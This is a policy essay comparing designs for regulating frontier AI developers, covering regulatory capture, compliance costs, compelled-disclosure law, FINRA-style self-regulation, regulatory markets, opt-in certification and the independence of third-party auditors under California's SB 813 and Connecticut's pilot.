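Even officials who know enough to regulate well may serve the industry instead of the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules mainly benefit the industry. If a rule shifts $300 million a year from the public to three companies, each gains $100 million a year on average and has a strong reason to lobby for it. The average American loses less than a dollar a year, so hardly anyone will lobby against it.

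One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled where American airlines could fly. It had not let in a new major airline since its creation in 1938. Congress began to dismantle those controls in 1978, and fares fell. A separate agency still inspected aircraft, and flying continued to get safer. The airline industry's capture of the board was therefore a good reason to end official control over who could compete, but not to end safety inspections.

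Ferguson suspects that AI companies want protection of the first kind. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in remarks that Mondaq quotes. He had accused companies that ask for both of seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" in September, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He objects to the combination. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities, without an exemption, wouldn't let developers agree on how fast to work or when to release a model.

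Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, also objects to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. He has an interest too, since he competes with those companies, but that doesn't make him wrong. OpenAI, however, spent years resisting regulation and lobbied against some of the bills it now endorses, which it would probably not have done if the rules simply favored large developers. But a company can sincerely oppose a rule and still try to shape it to its own advantage once it looks inevitable.

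A regulator may also become too lenient, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing. This can happen without bribery or even lobbying, because people who understand an industry tend to move back and forth between it and the government. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third now works for the California office that receives developers' incident reports. These moves don't show that anyone acted improperly. The field is so small that an agency that ruled out everyone with such connections might have nobody left to hire.

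Regulatory capture can keep out competitors or make regulators lenient, and these problems call for different remedies. Someone worried about excluding competitors will want fewer rules and higher thresholds, while someone worried about leniency will want inspectors with more independence and stronger powers. A short rule that applies only to the largest developers addresses both problems fairly well because it leaves little to negotiate.

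### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

In April 2026 Ferguson told senators that early, general regulation like the European Union's AI Act was "a recipe for killing innovation", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). No study appears to have measured what a frontier safety law has cost the developers it covers, so claims that the costs are ruinous or trivial are guesses. SB 53's duties began only in January 2026, and New York's law isn't in force yet.

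The GDPR, the European Union's 2018 privacy law, offers some indirect evidence. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. That result is alarming for anyone planning to regulate software, but the GDPR applied to almost every app that handled Europeans' personal data, including apps made by one person.

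Frontier laws mostly exempt small companies. A fixed compliance cost of $10 million a year would use up half the money of a start-up that had raised $20 million. But SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom $10 million is less than 2 per cent of revenue. Thomas adds that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so compliance costs would hardly keep anyone out. Ferguson's own account of the market fits this. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and saw the biggest risks to it in chips, power and construction.

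A large company can keep selling its older models during a 30-day review, but a new developer with six months of cash left would lose a sixth of the time it has to become profitable. A high revenue threshold would protect the new developer from this delay as well as from paperwork, but it would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can copy the model, run it privately and strip out its safeguards, often with very little computing. The developer can't monitor how people use the copies or shut them down, however much it spends. A general duty to do either would in practice ban open-weight models. OpenAI has asked Congress to exempt open models from national rules, but that would exempt the models that are hardest to recall if they turn out to be dangerous. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier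 probably outweighed the extra risk, and warned that this could change. A duty to test models before publication avoids both a ban and an exemption, since open developers can do that as easily as anyone else.

### Whether a state may compel disclosure

In the United States, the First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, and a duty to publish a safety framework forces a developer to speak. But in *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state may require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they offer. A statement that a model gave useful help with 12 of 200 pathogen tasks seems to qualify, but an estimate of the chance that the model will escape human control looks more like an opinion.

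In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California found two of the state's disclosure duties probably unconstitutional. One law made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The other made online services assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material. Only state officials would have seen those assessments, so keeping a disclosure confidential isn't enough to make it constitutional. But both laws concerned what people may lawfully say to each other, whereas a test of whether an AI model can help make a pathogen measures a dangerous ability of a product. A court could reasonably treat that difference as decisive. No court appears to have ruled on whether a frontier safety law unlawfully compels speech.

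A licence also raises the question of whether releasing a model is a kind of speech. In 1999 a panel of the same court held that encryption code was speech and that the government couldn't require a licence to publish it. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the judges never settled the question. Source code can express a programmer's ideas to another programmer, but nobody reads a model's weights, so it's harder to see what publishing them expresses.

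A duty to publish is one of the lightest a state can impose. If a developer persuades the courts to forbid it on free speech grounds, legislators who still want safety rules will have to choose among inspections, required safeguards and licences, all of which restrict developers more.

### Power over AI at home and abroad

Whoever can refuse a licence for an AI model has power over every company that needs one. A president could approve a donor's model in a week and leave a critic's in review until it was obsolete. Making the regulator independent of the president may not help much. Congress set up the FTC as an independent commission, but Trump fired its Democratic members, and Ferguson has said that Trump will set the federal government's AI policy.

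This is a serious argument against wide discretion, but refusing to pass a safety statute wouldn't take that discretion away. In June 2026 the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 without such a statute, and its framework for seeing models before release was still unpublished months later. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal could leave officials with less discretion than they have now. The danger of abuse is a reason to prefer Anthropic's draft, which requires the government to persuade a judge, to a licence that an official can simply withhold. It is also a reason to have several bodies check developers, since a president would have to pressure all of them.

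Some opponents think that any national rule will move development abroad. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) argues that governments must trade off the risk that companies exploit the most lenient rules against the risk that companies face a patchwork of conflicting demands if each country goes its own way. A state can limit the first risk by applying its rules to sales. The European Union can fine a developer that sells in Europe no matter where it trained the model, so moving the laboratory abroad doesn't exempt it. But a rule about sales doesn't cover accidents during training or testing, such as the Hugging Face breach.

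A rule might also let foreign rivals catch up. This is a strong objection to a speed limit on research that one country adopts alone, but a weak one to testing that delays releases while research continues. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If every release must wait for a 30-day review, their lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. If a speed limit halves their rate of progress instead, a rival working at its old speed gains half a month on them every month and catches up in a year.

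### Supervised self-regulation

A legislature can impose a duty and leave another body to work out the details. American securities law has done this since the 1930s. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a brokerage must join it to trade securities for the public. The industry funds FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

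FINRA can change its rules quickly. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA can also inspect members, fine them and bar them from the trade. Members can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

Thomas would give AI the same arrangement. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join an industry body. He suggests the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary group. In April he wrote that every major developer except xAI belonged to it. In his example, the Forum sets a score limit for a test of biological risk, and a developer whose model exceeds it must run further tests before release. If the developer releases the model without running them, the Forum could suspend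 the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could sue.

The arrangement answers the objection about knowledge well. People who build models would help write the tests, and fees from developers would fund higher salaries than government rules allow. But immediate rule changes are riskier in AI than in finance. If the Forum loosened a test that turned out to matter, a developer could release a dangerous model well before the 60 days were up, and nobody could recall it if the weights were public. It would be safer to let changes take effect at once only when they made the rules stricter.

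Capture is the obvious weakness, because the industry would be regulating itself by design. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market could quote prices in eighths of a dollar but almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police those dealers and hadn't stopped them. The SEC responded by requiring it to have more outsiders on its governing board.

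Thomas admits the danger, since an AI body might have only a dozen members, each very powerful, while FINRA has more than 3,000. He would give each member a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. If independent directors had to be a majority, as the SEC requires of FINRA, a body with 12 members would need at least 13 of these directors. He also points out that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, so a public procedure might be an improvement. It probably would improve on the present situation, but the argument is weaker when the alternative is an ordinary agency, which also has to consult the public before it makes a rule.

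The Constitution limits what the industry body could do alone, because Congress may not give governmental power to a private group that no public agency controls. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body would likewise need the agency's agreement before it put a developer out of business.

### Regulatory markets

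Hadfield and Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that legislatures and agencies can't turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough. They think industry bodies can, but that private companies then decide questions about values that voters should control, such as how much safety to give up for faster progress.

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government decide what results it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Each developer must hire one of these regulators, which compete for its business. The government sets no technical rules, but it audits the regulators and can take away their licences. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better ways of regulating. A bank's private regulator, for example, might build software that continually samples the bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems behave. A regulator could also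 hold licences in several countries, which would spare developers some of the conflicting demands that Lancieri describes.

The model works best where bad results are common enough to count. Officials can compare the accident rates of two fleets of self-driving cars, and soon learn which private regulator is doing its job. They can't do this with pandemics. If a failure has probability p each time, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is about e^(−np). To be 95 per cent confident that the probability is no higher than p, you need enough trials without a failure that

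e^(−np) < 0.05, which means n > 3 ÷ p.

Showing that the risk of catastrophe is below one in a million per release would therefore take about three million safe releases.

The government would have to measure something else, such as how often a model helps with dangerous requests. Showing that this happens less than once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 test requests without a failure, which is practical. But a model can pass that test and still help someone who asks in a way nobody has thought to try. Thomas makes the related objection that the government must run its own tests to know whether private regulators' results are valid, so it duplicates their work and needs the experts it was supposed to do without.

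### Certification that developers may refuse

Under Ball's less strict proposal, the government would authorize several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods, and a developer could choose to be certified by one of them or by none. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, but would still be liable for harm its models did without such misuse.

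Most of the objections to the state are weak here, because no official writes a technical standard or can keep a model off the market, and a small company that can't afford certification is no worse off. But the developers that most underestimate their own danger would have the least reason to join. Suppose a developer believes it has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of having to pay $10 billion because of misuse. The protection is worth $10 million a year to it, so it will accept certification that costs less than that. A rival that puts its own chance at one in 100,000 values the protection at only $100,000 and stays out. Little is lost if the rival is right, but it may have underestimated its risk.

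The scheme is also voluntary only for the developer, not for the people its models endanger. If a criminal uses a certified model to make a pathogen, a nurse who catches the disease loses any claim she might have had against the developer, and the criminal is unlikely to be able to pay her. Ball could answer that certification makes her infection less likely, and that her claim was doubtful anyway because a court might have blamed only the criminal. That may be a good bargain for her, but the legislature would be making it on her behalf.

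According to Thomas, the private-governance model gives companies a strong incentive to join a strict body. If one member's failure leads the government to withdraw the body's authorization, every member loses its protection. Careful companies therefore have a reason to avoid careless ones, much as nuclear operators had a reason to watch each other. The incentive is weaker in a small body, whose two or three members might all be equally careless.

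### Verifiers in California and Connecticut

In September 2026 California adopted a cautious version of these ideas. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", private auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The statute expressly makes hiring one voluntary (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone sues a developer for harm, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

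A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 nobody may sell an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the developer within the past 12 months. Governor Gavin Newsom then issued an order bringing the deadline for the designation criteria forward to May 2027. He also asked for advice on placing verifiers inside frontier developers' offices and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

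Connecticut's pilot is similar. According to AI Frontiers, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it. The federal FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier.

| Design | Who writes the detailed rules | Who pays the checker | Who can overrule it | Can a developer stay out? |
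|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised self-regulation (Thomas) | The industry body | All members, through fees | The supervising agency, then the courts | No |
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Private regulators, to achieve results the government sets | The developer | The government, which licenses and audits the regulators | No, but it can choose its regulator |
| Opt-in certification (Ball) | Private bodies | Typically the developer | The government, which authorizes the bodies | Yes, without the liability protection |
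| California's SB 813 | Verifiers, under the state's criteria | The developer, at market rates | The state agency can end a designation, and courts can discount an audit | Yes |
| Connecticut's pilot | Verifiers the state approves | Typically the developer | Courts can still find a certified company liable | Yes |

### Checkers who depend on their clients

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state couldn't let industry "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But a developer in California can still choose and pay its own auditor. AI Frontiers describes this as the key flaw in verification schemes. Lorica repeats a common warning from finance, where banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 crisis, and many shaky ones received top grades.

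SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result of an audit, which removes the most direct financial pressure on the verifier but not all of it. Suppose a verifier earns $10 million for an annual audit and expects the developer to rehire it for another five years if all goes well. A bad report would put $50 million in future fees at risk, even though the contract doesn't link the fee to the result.

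The way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect what they report, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that under this system auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as breaking the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

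Most of this would transfer to AI. An agency could collect fees from all the developers, choose a verifier for each, and have a second team repeat part of the work. With perhaps five developers and a few verifiers, everybody would know each other, but a developer still couldn't dismiss the verifier that failed it. Repeating the measurements would be harder than it is for chimney smoke, which anyone with the right equipment can check. Experts still disagree about how to test whether a model will escape control, so even an honest auditor may have no good test to run.

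Other writers would replace the verifiers. AI Frontiers argues for compulsory insurance, and Lorica argues for something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organization that has long tested how products fail, using its own standards. FINRA's members already pay into a common budget and can't take their fees elsewhere. This solves the problem of auditors who depend on their clients, but the industry still has seats on the board.

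### What each objection supports

Supervised self-regulation should appeal to people who mainly fear ignorant officials, because it involves the developers, who know most. That involvement should make it the least appealing design to people who mainly fear regulatory capture. They should prefer a short rule written by legislators, with auditors whom the developers can't choose. No design fully satisfies both groups, but a legislature can compromise by letting developers help design the tests while someone else decides what counts as passing.

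The objection about cost is a reason for a high revenue threshold, or for certification that small companies can ignore. The speech objection is a reason to prefer audits to published assessments, since an auditor can examine a developer's systems without making the developer express an opinion. It may also be a reason to prefer Ball's scheme, because a developer that chooses to be certified has agreed to the disclosures that come with it. People who fear the state's power have reason to prefer several licensed checkers to one agency, and those who fear losing business abroad have reason to prefer private regulators that several countries recognize.

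Supervised self-regulation and regulatory markets are both mandatory, even though private bodies write most of the rules. The law penalizes a developer that refuses to submit to them. The verification requirement in the FRONTIER Act is mandatory too. These designs answer objections to officials writing technical rules, but they don't answer the objection that the state may not compel a company that has harmed nobody.

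SB 813 and the Connecticut pilot do not require developers to be audited. California's mandatory registration rule applies to auditors, not developers. Ball's certification is also voluntary, as long as a developer that declines it faces only the liability it would have faced anyway. If a legislature first made all developers strictly liable for every misuse of their models and then exempted the certified ones, declining could become so expensive that certification would be voluntary in name only.

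Some supporters of verification want it to be mandatory for some risks. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, the organization that turned Ball's idea into a model bill, accepts voluntary participation for ordinary harm to people and property, but thinks the stakes are too high for it when the risk is cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control or recursive self-improvement. This division is sensible because a developer that stays out of a voluntary scheme is still liable for ordinary accidents, but liability is a poor substitute for checks against a pandemic.
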